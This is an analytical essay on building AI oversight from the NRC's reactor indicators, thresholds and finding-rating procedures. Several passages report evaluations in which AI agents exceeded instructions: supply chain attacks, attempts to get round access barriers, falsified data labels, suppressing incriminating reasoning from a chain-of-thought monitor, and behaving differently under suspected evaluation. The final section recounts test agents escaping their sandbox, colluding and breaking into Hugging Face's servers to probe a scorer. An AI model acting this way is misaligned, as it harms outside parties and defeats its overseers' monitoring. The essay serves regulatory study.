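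A regulator also has to define "unauthorised". In an AISI evaluation with live internet access, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network. OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. Unless each task has written limits on what the agent may do, two honest reviewers could count different numbers of unauthorised actions in the same log.

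By itself, this indicator gives developers an incentive to look less often, because that is the easiest way to reduce the count. It is therefore paired with monitoring coverage, much as drill success is paired with drill participation. But a developer could monitor every agent-hour and still see the count fall because the model had become harder to read. OpenAI's monitor, for example, relies on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. Developers might also report the count dishonestly.

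### Two models, opposite rankings

AISI's results from September 2026 show how much a rate depends on the test. AISI gave models difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and watched for attacks on software outside the assignment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. These rates count only completed attacks, so they would miss smaller ways a model could exceed its instructions.

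Other tests rank GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the other way round.

| Tester and behaviour counted | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed supply chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: substantial attack on a planted, off-limits target | 0% | 55.4% |
| OpenAI: attempt to get round a warning or access barrier | 19% | 64% |
| OpenAI: serious flag in simulated staff coding tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% |
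| Apollo Research: falsified data labels | 0.17% | 36% |

Four other tests disagree with AISI's, but that doesn't show that AISI's test is faulty. Three of the four are the developer's own, and each covers a narrow kind of behaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra and found that the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether its aims match those of the people it serves). If a regulator relied on a single test, its choice of test would determine the ranking.

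AISI's figures support a comparison between models within the test. Under the same conditions, the newest of three models completed these attacks most often, which would be a good reason for an inspector to ask OpenAI what had changed.

The figures do not measure how likely GPT-6 Astra is to attack somebody when a customer uses it, so multiplying 29.2% by the number of tasks that people give the model would produce a meaningless figure. AISI switched off the classifiers meant to block such attacks and designed the situation around earlier incidents. The model often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes took that as approval. It may also have behaved differently when it suspected it was in a simulation.

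Small changes in the instructions matter too. OpenAI's system card gives results from an earlier set of AISI runs, in which GPT-6 Astra showed this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%). A developer that could choose the wording could therefore largely determine its score. But clear instructions are also a protection, and a regulator should want developers to use them.

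Developers could usefully report how a model behaves both with and without safeguards. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome in 18.8% of tests, and in 8.0% once OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. For GPT-6 Astra the figures were 3.4% and 3.0%. The rate without the policy works as a key risk indicator because it describes the model's own tendencies. The difference between the two rates is evidence of how effective the control is. A regulator that saw only the rates with the policy would know that GPT-6 Astra did better, but not that its result depended very little on the policy.

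Tests like AISI's therefore work best as a leading indicator alongside the count of unauthorised actions in actual use. The regulator could run the same tests on every major model before release, and later use the count to check whether their predictions were right.

### Management indicators and developers' frameworks

The two organisational indicators in the last rows are easier to measure, though a company can distort them without lying. Median days to close a safety issue will fall if staff fix the simple issues and leave the hard ones open. Counting the age of every open issue as well removes most of the incentive to do this. For safety reviews, public releases alone would give too small a sample, perhaps a handful a year, so the indicator includes launches inside the company. A high figure shows that reviews happened on time, but inspectors would have to judge their quality.

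Developers' written frameworks offer little to build on so far. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from Campos and colleagues. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any developer on each criterion.

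| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

Risk tolerances and key indicators fall under analysis and evaluation, the category with the lowest maximum score. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The method of Campos and colleagues starts from a defined risk tolerance, because a developer that has not said how much risk it will accept cannot show that a control score is high enough.

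The scores have three limitations. Both works come from the research organisation SaferAI and share several authors, so a low score may partly mean that a developer does not follow SaferAI's approach. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, and a developer may do more, or less, than it has promised. The scores date from December 2025 and do not reflect later revisions.

The gap in governance is the most useful result for a regulator. The median developer scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, yet the ceiling for governance as a whole was 75%. Some developers already do much of what the others leave out, and these practices come from other industries and need no new science. A regulator could therefore require figures on incident handling and internal governance first, while testers work out which measures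 of model behaviour should have thresholds.

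## Setting thresholds with few developers and fast-changing models

The regulator must decide how many missed thefts or late safety reviews are acceptable before those figures can trigger a response. The NRC mostly based the threshold between Green and White on how the industry had performed, and it used risk models for the higher thresholds where it could. Neither method is easy to apply to a handful of AI companies.

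### How the NRC drew its lines

Travers (1999) explains in *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* how NRC staff set the first thresholds. For the Green/White line, the industry supplied charts of the worst value each plant had recorded on an indicator, and the staff chose a round number that left about 95% of plants on the Green side. Plants averaged 2.1 unplanned shutdowns a year, and the vast majority had stayed below 3 for three years, so the staff set the line at 3. They rejected the mean plus two standard deviations (a measure of spread) because a few very poor plants could have raised that line and made it more lenient for everyone. At Salem 2 in New Jersey, a fourth unplanned shutdown moved the indicator into White in the second quarter of 2016, according to NRC data.

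To set the higher thresholds, analysts used 25 risk models of individual plants. They raised the assumed frequency of ordinary shutdowns and watched how much the core damage frequency rose. Yellow began where it had risen by 1 in 100,000 per year, and Red where it had risen by 1 in 10,000 per year. The resulting thresholds varied a good deal between plants.

| Reactor | Shutdowns a year that add 1 in 100,000 | Shutdowns a year that add 1 in 10,000 |
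|---|---|---|
| Palo Verde | 5 to 6 | Under 30 |
| San Onofre | 6.4 | About 50 |
| Perry | 9 | Over 50 |
| Kewaunee | Over 10 | About 35 |
| Surry | Over 10 | Over 100 |

The staff put the Yellow line at 6, near the bottom of the range. They set the Red line at 25, though they described such a high figure as "realistically unachievable". Commissioner Dicus objected in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999) that the Red line should be meaningful on its own, whatever other warnings might come first, but the line is still 25.

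These thresholds are less scientific than they look. The NRC had no numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so it borrowed 1 in 100,000 from its guidance on permanent changes to a plant's licence. Risk models also give inconsistent results. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) compared Callaway and Wolf Creek, two plants built to the same design, and found that some events were reportedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek.

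Some indicators have no Red threshold, and a few have no Yellow threshold either. Like unplanned power changes, safety system failures have no threshold beyond White, because the NRC could not tie them to risk data. Coolant leakage has no Red threshold because a plant that exceeds its licence limit has to shut down soon afterwards anyway. For emergency drills and radiation exposure, the agency found no risk basis for closing a plant at a given score. Dicus disliked these missing thresholds too, because they seemed to imply that no performance in those areas, however bad, would be unacceptable.

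The threshold for emergency drills had especially weak support. NRC staff inferred from old inspection reports that plants had succeeded in about 96% of 1,410 drill tasks. They estimated the normal variation at 9.7 percentage points, using a method they admitted might not be rigorous, then subtracted it from the average and rounded up to 90%. A textbook calculation for a plant with 120 results over two years gives a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, so an average plant would almost never fall below 90% by chance. An AI regulator should not hold itself to a standard of proof that the NRC did not meet, but the NRC could accept some rough thresholds because others in the scheme had better support.

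### Eight companies are too few

The 95% method does not work when there are only a few companies. If a regulator collects one result from each of eight developers, it cannot set a threshold that exactly 95% of them meet, because that would be 7.6 companies. The closest it can get is seven developers (87.5%) or all eight.

If none of the eight results is left out, the line sits at the worst one. Each result has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of ordinary results exceed. There is therefore a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that all eight fall below it, which makes the line too strict. On average, one ordinary result in nine would cross the line, about twice as many as intended.

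| Independent results | Chance that the worst lies beyond the true 95th percentile |
|---|---|
| 8 | 34% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99% |

An AI regulator would need 59 results to be 95% confident that the worst one lay beyond the intended threshold, the 95th percentile. The United States had roughly 100 reactors in 2000, enough for the NRC to see where normal performance ended and set the threshold so that outliers fell beyond it.

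Collecting results for longer helps less than you would expect from the number of results, because a developer with weak security in March will probably still have weak security in June. Eight developers reporting for eight quarters would produce 64 results. If half of the variation comes from lasting differences between developers, a standard adjustment for repeated measurements makes those 64 results equivalent to about 14 independent ones. Most of the models behind the early results would also be obsolete by the end of the two years.

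The developers are not independent of one another either. They use similar training methods and read the same research, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. A new attack could therefore make all eight results worse in the same quarter. A threshold based on a single quarter's results would be too lenient if such an attack had just appeared and too strict if none had.

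Even with 100 developers, the method would identify what is normal, which may not be safe. The NRC checked its Green/White lines by testing them in a sample of risk models, and found that performance at the line would raise a plant's core damage frequency by less than 1 in 100,000 per year. Without a similar check, an AI regulator could rate every developer Green because they were all equally weak.

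Scores may also be too close together for an outlier threshold to distinguish meaningfully between companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 AI models in tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Those tests measure capability, but if safeguard scores were as close, a small change in the test could decide which company was rated White.

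### Counts, rates and growing use

A reactor runs for a similar number of hours each year, so the number and rate of its shutdowns rise and fall together. AI use can grow much faster. In the invented example below, the hours that a developer's agents run double every quarter, and the agents cause serious incidents at a constant rate of two per million hours.

| Quarter | Agent-hours | Incidents | Incidents per million hours | 95% range for the true rate |
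|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 2 | 2 | 0.2 to 7.2 |
| 2 | 2 million | 4 | 2 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| 3 | 4 million | 8 | 2 | 0.9 to 3.9 |
| 4 | 8 million | 16 | 2 | 1.1 to 3.2 |

A fixed threshold of ten incidents would move the developer to White in the fourth quarter even though its safeguards had not changed. If growth continued, the count would eventually cross any fixed threshold. A threshold based on incidents per hour avoids this, provided the regulator accounts for differences in what models do in an hour.

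But even at a constant rate, the public suffers eight times as many incidents in the fourth quarter as in the first, because use has grown. If society would tolerate at most 16 incidents a quarter from this developer, the permitted rate falls over that period from 16 per million hours to 2. The regulator therefore needs the rate to judge the developer's safeguards and the count to judge whether the total is still acceptable.

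The last column of the table is calculated from the Poisson distribution, which applies to events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is *m* per quarter, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!. A developer that averages two incidents a quarter has about a 5% chance of recording five or more by chance alone, and one that averages 16 has about a 6% chance of recording 23 or more. Thresholds of 5 and 23 would therefore give the two developers nearly the same risk of a false alarm.

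If deteriorating safeguards doubled the true incident rate at both companies, the larger one would cross its threshold in that quarter about 96% of the time, and the smaller one only 37% of the time. Travers says an indicator is sensitive only if the change that matters for risk is bigger than the ordinary fluctuations. Indicators will often fail that condition at small developers, and also at large ones when incidents are rare.

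A quarter with no incidents can also be misleading. If the true rate is *r* per hour, the chance of no incidents in *N* hours is e⁻ʳᴺ, which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. The 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is then about 3/*N*. A small developer with no incidents in a million hours could still have a true rate as high as three per million. A larger developer with two incidents in eight million hours has an upper bound of about 0.8 per million, so its record is stronger evidence of safety than the small developer's.

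A regulator must therefore decide who bears the burden of proof. It could rate a developer White only when the whole range lies above the threshold, which would let small companies stay Green on very little evidence. Or it could rate a developer Green only when the upper bound lies below the threshold, which would penalise companies for being small. The NRC avoids the question by comparing the reported figure directly with the threshold. For AI, a fair compromise might be to leave an indicator uncoloured and rely on tests and inspections until a developer has accumulated enough hours.

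All of this assumes that incidents are independent, and AI incidents may not be. Thousands of copies of one model share its faults, so a single bad update could cause 50 incidents in an afternoon. The Poisson ranges would then be too narrow. Developers could report the number of separate causes alongside the number of incidents, so that the regulator can tell when many incidents share a cause.

### Tests and models that do not last

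A regulator also needs capability tests that can still distinguish one level of danger from the next. Tests can quickly stop being able to do this, as happened with FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026, while GPT-5.5 later reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, corrected the problem set during the year, so the early and late scores may not be strictly comparable. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

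METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete, in terms of the time a skilled person would need, is also nearing its upper limit. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable (it also regards its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust). When METR revised the suite earlier, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones, its estimate of the pace of progress rose sharply, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Some of that rise was probably real, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds faster growth after April 2024. But a regulator with a threshold on the old scale would have had trouble separating a change in the models from a change in the test.

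The leading model changes quickly too. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the median leader has held first place for about seven weeks, roughly half a reporting quarter. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes GPT-4's time in first place as a record. The seven-week figure overstates the problem somewhat, because the lead passes between companies and a model stays in use after it loses first place. Even so, an indicator averaged over four quarters, like the NRC's count of shutdowns, would mix results from several generations of models.

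Small differences on such an index mean little. Claude Fable 5 took the lead with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani, but the uncertainty range Epoch AI gives for an older model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide. By November 2026 the top score was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, according to the website Globaia. Epoch also recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. If a law set a threshold at 165, a model could cross it months after release even if nobody had changed the model.

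A model's score also depends on how evaluators treat refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions because of its safety rules. Evaluators could count these refusals as failures or pass the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One company's tests used the older model on about 8% of tasks. Any threshold that refers to a test therefore has to specify the version, the budget and the treatment of refusals.

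### Alternatives to an industry baseline

A regulator could compare each developer's results with that developer's past results. This does not require other developers for comparison, and it suits a regulator that mainly wants to notice deterioration. In the best version, testers give the old and new models the same tasks under the same conditions, so that the result does not depend on what other companies did that year. The drawback is that a company with poor safeguards starts with an easy target, while a company that improves makes its next target harder. A new developer has no baseline. Comparison with past results can therefore justify a question from an inspector, but the regulator also needs a minimum standard.

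A stated risk tolerance could serve as that standard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. American aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

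Those numbers are persuasive because engineers can estimate the risks. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates still too unreliable for a strict decision rule, and they warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using the risk tolerance to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those. Campos and colleagues are stricter, and would let a developer divide the tolerance between capabilities but not exceed it. For a regulator that has to defend its decisions in public, Koessler and colleagues' approach is better for now, because a company could challenge almost any estimate that the regulator used to halt its work.

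The total risk also grows with the number of companies. If each of eight developers keeps its yearly chance of causing a given disaster at 1%, and the risks are independent, the yearly chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. A limit on the total risk to society therefore has to be divided among the companies, and somebody has to decide whether a new entrant gets a share.

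The NRC often used expert judgment, the least elegant alternative. It had no past data on drill participation, so a panel from the agency and the industry agreed on a threshold of 80%, which some NRC inspectors thought too generous to be meaningful. For workers' radiation exposure, a similar panel looked at data from 28 sites and proposed White at six or more occurrences in three years. It set Yellow at double that number and planned to review it after a year's experience. By March 2000 the NRC had seen more data and changed the thresholds to more than two occurrences in a single year for White and more than five for Yellow.

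That quick correction is the best argument for the approach. In 1999 Dicus asked for periodic reviews of all the thresholds, because standards that suited the industry then might not suit it ten years later. The NRC later did less well at this, and in 2025 it abandoned a review of the indicators. An AI regulator should write the review date into the rule, along with triggers for an earlier review, such as a model scoring above 90% on the test. It should keep the old threshold in force until a new one replaces it, because otherwise companies will gain from delay.

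Indicators that measure the organisation avoid much of the problem of model turnover, because a company's review process can outlast many models. Their thresholds can also come from a requirement instead of a statistical baseline. The NRC did this for coolant leakage, where White starts at 50% of the licence limit and Yellow at 100%. If the law required a safety review before every launch, a regulator could judge an 80% review rate too low without data from 59 companies.

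The NRC was wary of such measures, though. It rejected an indicator for emergency training because completing a course does not guarantee good performance. It also rejected one for corrective actions completed on time, because plants had different rules for documenting the actions and defined "on time" differently. Both objections apply to AI developers, so an AI regulator would have to define a completed review and a closed safety issue before it could set any threshold.

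No single method suits all eight of the candidate indicators. A workable first set of White lines might look like this.

| Indicator | Basis for the White line | When to review the line |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team success | The developer's previous model, facing the same attacks, plus a fixed minimum | Each major release |
| Jailbreak effort | Expert panel | Each major release |
| Missed thefts | Expert panel | After a year of exercises |
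| Access to weights | The developer's own past figures | Every year |
| Unauthorised actions | A tolerated total, converted into a rate | Whenever use doubles |
| Monitoring coverage | Legal requirement | Every year |
| Time to close | Expert panel | After a year of reports |
| Reviews on time | Legal requirement | When the definition of a launch changes |

Few of these indicators could support a Red line, because nobody can yet say what rate of missed thefts or late reviews should stop a company from operating. A regulator could invent a number, but it might be one that no company is likely to reach, like the NRC's Red line of 25 shutdowns for nuclear plants. NRC staff set no Red line for emergency drills, arguing that inspectors were better placed to identify performance that bad than a self-reported indicator was.

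## Rating how serious a finding is without a mature risk model

A regulator can leave the worst cases to inspectors only if it has a way to decide how serious each case is. The NRC has a written procedure for this, which produces a numerical risk estimate for most equipment faults. An AI regulator could copy the procedure, but without a mature risk model it would need something else to replace that estimate.

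### From a deficiency to a colour

The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual chapter in force since May, starts from a deficiency, meaning something the operator did badly. If a safety pump doesn't work, that is a "degraded condition", and the deficiency is what caused it, such as the failure to write an adequate maintenance procedure. If the pump broke at random and nobody performed badly, the NRC treats the failure as part of the ordinary risk of a large plant and gives it no colour. Breaking a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a deficiency.

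The rating then takes six steps.

1. An inspector decides whether the deficiency is minor. A minor one never becomes a finding.
2. The inspector answers screening questions that pick out findings of clearly very low significance. These are Green.
3. For the rest, a risk analyst estimates how much the deficiency raised the plant's core damage frequency.
4. A panel of NRC managers chooses a preliminary colour.
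5. The operator accepts it, replies in writing or argues its case at a public conference.
6. The panel considers the reply, and the NRC issues the final colour.

As before, White begins above a rise of 1 in a million per year, Yellow above 1 in 100,000 and Red above 1 in 10,000.

The NRC aims to finish rating a finding within 255 days of identifying the problem. Only its staff decide the rating. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021), talks with the operator are not a negotiation, and the staff do not need proof of every assumption, but they must justify any colour above Green.

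### A broken generator

The invented plant from the first section illustrates the third step. Losing all power there normally adds 0.000005 per year to the core damage frequency, or 0.00005 with one generator broken. Suppose the generator broke because staff skipped a maintenance step, and was out of action for 73 days, a fifth of a year. The average over the year is 0.2 × 0.00005 + 0.8 × 0.000005 = 0.000014. Subtracting the normal 0.000005 leaves a rise of 9 in a million, so the finding is White.

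The same fault can receive three colours, depending on how long it lasted.

| Days out of action | Rise, per million years | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.99 | Green |
| 9 | 1.1 | White |
| 81 | 9.99 | White |
| 82 | 10.1 | Yellow |
| 365 | 45 | Yellow |

A one-day disagreement about when the generator failed can therefore change the result, and for a hidden fault nobody may know the exact day.

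The calculation changes if the maintenance error itself cuts off outside power. Because that event has happened, analysts set its frequency to 1 and calculate how likely everything else was to fail. For this plant, that gives 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001. Subtracting the normal risk leaves 0.000095, which is Yellow and almost Red, even if the generators started at once and nobody was in danger. The NRC applied the same logic in a letter about a loss of cooling at a shut-down reactor. The operators restored cooling in time and the event had no safety consequence, but the NRC still gave it a preliminary rating of greater than Green. AI regulation badly needs to rate near misses this way, because a regulator that rated only actual damage would learn nothing from them.

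Another NRC rule would transfer less well. When two unrelated deficiencies overlap in time, the staff rate each as if the other were absent. They also ignore random failures that coincided with the deficiency, and assign equipment that was out for planned testing only its usual chance of being unavailable. This is fair to the operator, because the colour of a finding then depends only on the operator's own mistakes. The NRC accepts that rating everything together could give a much more serious result, and relies on the action matrix to combine separate findings.

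### What the reactor model depends on

About 100 American reactors have run for the 25 years since the scheme began, or some 2,500 reactor-years, without core damage. That is a good record, but it cannot confirm the NRC's numbers. It puts the 95% upper bound on the accident frequency at about 3 ÷ 2,500, or one accident in 800 reactor-years, while the threshold for a Red finding is more than ten times lower.

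Analysts calculate the small numbers from how the parts of a plant fail. Plants test their generators, valves and pumps repeatedly, so analysts can count how often each kind fails. Drawings show which equipment depends on the same power supply or cooling water, so the model can account for failures with a shared cause. Even then, the NRC calls its models approximations and says their greatest value is the insight they give into how a plant operates. An experienced inspector needs 18 to 24 months of training to start running them independently.

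AI developers have some of these ingredients. They know how they trained a model, but they cannot list the ways it might fail, whereas an engineer can do this for a cooling system. They have failure rates for some safeguards, measured against particular attacks on a particular version. They also have a great many hours of use, though much of that use was of models they have since replaced.

Failures are also harder to treat as independent in AI than in a nuclear plant, because a capable agent that gets past one barrier may look for a way past the next. Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each fails once in a hundred attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a million attempts. If an agent that has beaten the first has a 50% chance of beating each of the others, all three fail once in 400. In that case, assuming independence understates the risk by a factor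 of 2,500, and testing each safeguard on its own would not reveal the error.

### Attempts to model AI risk

Researchers have tried to build the missing model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a general method and a workbook to guide assessors. They first sample from a wide space of possible hazards, since nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose system. They then trace chains of cause and effect, forward from a hazard to the harm it could do and backward from a harm to its possible causes. They estimate the risk along each chain and record their reasoning and uncertainty. A regulator can inspect and challenge this work, but cannot tell from a sample of hazards whether the assessors found the important ones.

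SaferAI addresses a narrower problem with a method closer to the NRC's. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a set of attack scenarios and estimates the harm criminals would do without AI. It describes their attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. Estimators then judge how the risk factors would change if criminals had a model with given scores on the cybersecurity benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines their estimates, and repeated sampling from it produces a range for the total harm.

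Like the NRC, SaferAI measures a rise in risk above a baseline. But while an NRC analyst can look up how often a type of generator fails to start, SaferAI's estimators have to judge how much a model with a given benchmark score would help a criminal. A companion work, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), draws on the nuclear literature and on earlier surveys of experts about critical infrastructure. Such surveys usually ask each expert for a range as well as a best guess, so that the final estimate has a margin of error that reflects the experts' uncertainty.

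SaferAI compares estimates from experts with estimates from language models. The models can inexpensively repeat the exercise for every new release. But they were trained on much of the same literature that the experts read, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. A regulator would also have to explain why it was relying on the same kind of product it regulates to estimate how dangerous that product is.

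The uncertainty grows with each step in the chain. Suppose an estimate multiplies four quantities (the number of attackers, their attempts per year, their chance of success and the damage from each success) and the experts know each one only to within a factor of 3 either way. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 3 to the power of √4, which is 9. With ten such quantities, the factor is about 32. If the experts share a mistaken view of AI, the errors all go in the same direction, and even four quantities can make the product wrong by a factor of 81.

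These models may still be good enough to compare findings. If nobody knows how many criminals would attempt an attack, that uncertainty affects the risk with a working safeguard and the risk with a broken one equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. A regulator could then say with some confidence that one deficiency raised a risk five times as much as another. Such comparisons aren't enough to assign the NRC's colours, because the thresholds between colours are absolute amounts of added risk.

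### What uncertainty does to a colour

A finding that analysts estimate at 3 in a million per year is White. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way, the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million, well inside Green, to 90 in a million, near the top of Yellow. The table shows the chance of each colour, assuming the true value has a 90% chance of lying within the stated range and follows a lognormal distribution. Under this distribution, the estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

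| Uncertainty either way | Green | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 5% | 91% | 4% | Under 1% |
| Factor of 30 | 30% | 42% | 24% | 4% |

With a factor of 3, White is almost certainly right. With a factor of 30, it is the likeliest colour and still probably wrong.

The rating also depends on which average is used. The figure of 3 in a million is the median, the value the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. The mean of the same distribution is about 25 in a million, which is Yellow, because the high possible values are so much larger than the low ones. A developer would argue for the median and its critics for the mean, from the same evidence.

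The NRC protects against this problem mainly by using wide colour bands. White and Yellow each cover a tenfold range, which leaves room for ordinary disagreement over assumptions. The NRC also tells staff to explain the assumptions that matter most, and not to err on the side of caution merely because they are unsure. It tolerates more uncertainty in a rating than in a licensing decision, because a rating concerns a past fault that the operator has usually corrected, and is used to decide what the staff should do next. An AI regulator could make the same argument for a rating that leads only to an extra inspection, but the argument would be weak for a rating used to stop a developer's work.

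### How the NRC rates findings without a risk number

The best reply is that the NRC itself rates findings without core damage frequency in several of its cornerstones. Its procedures for security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety use flow charts, tables and points to assign each finding a colour. NRC staff drew on expert judgment when they developed these procedures.

For most faults in a plant's physical security, inspectors use two tables. According to the NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2026), the first uses three levels to rate how likely an attacker would be to discover and exploit the weakness. A weakness written into the plant's procedures scores higher than one guard's mistake, because someone watching the site could predict it. If several criteria apply, inspectors average their scores. The second table rates the effect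 on the plant's protection as low, medium or high. Inspectors then combine the two ratings on a grid to find the significance.

Other security procedures are more specific. If staff leave sensitive security documents unattended, the rating depends on the type of information, where it was left, for how long, and whether any electronic copy was protected by approved encryption. Inside the plant's protected area, the finding is always Green because everyone there without an escort has passed a background check.

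The NRC's *Cybersecurity Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026) comes closest to what an AI regulator would need. If a cyberattack has already harmed a safety, security or emergency function, the inspector goes straight to a chart for that function. Otherwise, the inspector assesses whether the deficiency would make a harmful attack possible by checking whether attackers have a way in, whether the equipment has a weakness they could exploit, and whether the operator could detect and stop them. If there is no way in, the finding is of very low significance. Inspectors cannot combine several deficiencies into a more serious one, and if one deficiency occurs in many places, the worst example sets the rating.

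For radiation exposure of the public, the NRC uses a set of linked diagrams, and inspectors follow every branch that applies. Some findings fit none of these procedures. Managers can rate them with the NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, which lets them combine numbers and judgment. An older version, the NRC's *Appendix M* (2012), lists factors for them to consider, including how badly the equipment had deteriorated, how long the problem lasted, whether the operator missed chances to find it, and how likely recovery was. Under the current version, managers may not use the procedure merely because another one has produced a colour that seems too high or too low. Without that ban, they would soon use it to replace ratings they disliked.

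Operators can dispute a rating at the conference and then on appeal, but they cannot appeal if they passed up the chance to present their case first, according to the NRC's *Security Significance Determination Process for Power Reactors* (2026). When inspectors disagree about whether a deficiency is minor or Green, a review board decides. Outside critics have fewer ways to challenge a rating. Since September 2001, the NRC has restricted public access to its models of individual plants, and it admits that this has made open discussion of the risks harder.

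The NRC's own records contain some of the most damaging evidence against the tables. The NRC issued its first physical security procedure in April 2000, found it "incompatible" with rating inspection findings, and replaced it within a year. For unattended documents, it used to rely on qualitative considerations and managers' discretion, which did not give consistent or repeatable results. The newer decision tree is more consistent partly because it leaves out factors such as whether an unauthorised person read the document. The NRC's reason for leaving this out is that the operator cannot necessarily control it.

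So the NRC's example supports using decision tables for AI, with two reservations. The NRC needed several attempts to produce usable tables, even for fences, locks and documents. It also already knew what the worst outcome was and which equipment an attacker would have to destroy to cause it.

### A decision table for AI findings

A table for AI could use six factors. The proposed levels below are meant to let an inspector rate a finding without estimating a probability.

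| Factor | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | None outside the developer | Outsiders lose data or control of systems but can recover | Deaths or lasting damage to essential services |
| Harm possible | Small and local | Serious for a few organisations | Deaths or disruption across many organisations |
| Safeguards that failed | One | Several of one kind | Both those that prevent harm and those that detect it |
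| Safeguards left | Two or more independent ones | One | None |
| Scale | One | Several | Hundreds |
| Recurrence | First of its kind | Earlier warning signs | Same kind of failure after an attempted repair |

The inspector finds a starting colour from the harm that was possible and the safeguards that were left.

| Harm possible | Two or more safeguards left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
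| Low | Green | Green | White |
| Medium | Green | White | Yellow |
| High | White | Yellow | Red |

The colour goes up one step if at least two of the other three factors (safeguards that failed, scale and recurrence) are High. Actual harm only sets a minimum colour, which is White for Medium harm and Red for High, so a near miss can still be Red, as it can at a reactor.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

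In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported in August that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator access to a group of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied private data into a public dataset. The agents also used an outside customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and an account on a service OpenAI did not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

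METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack whose main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The trouble had begun weeks earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
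|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI responds to an outage, finds a serious compromise and makes repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
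| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
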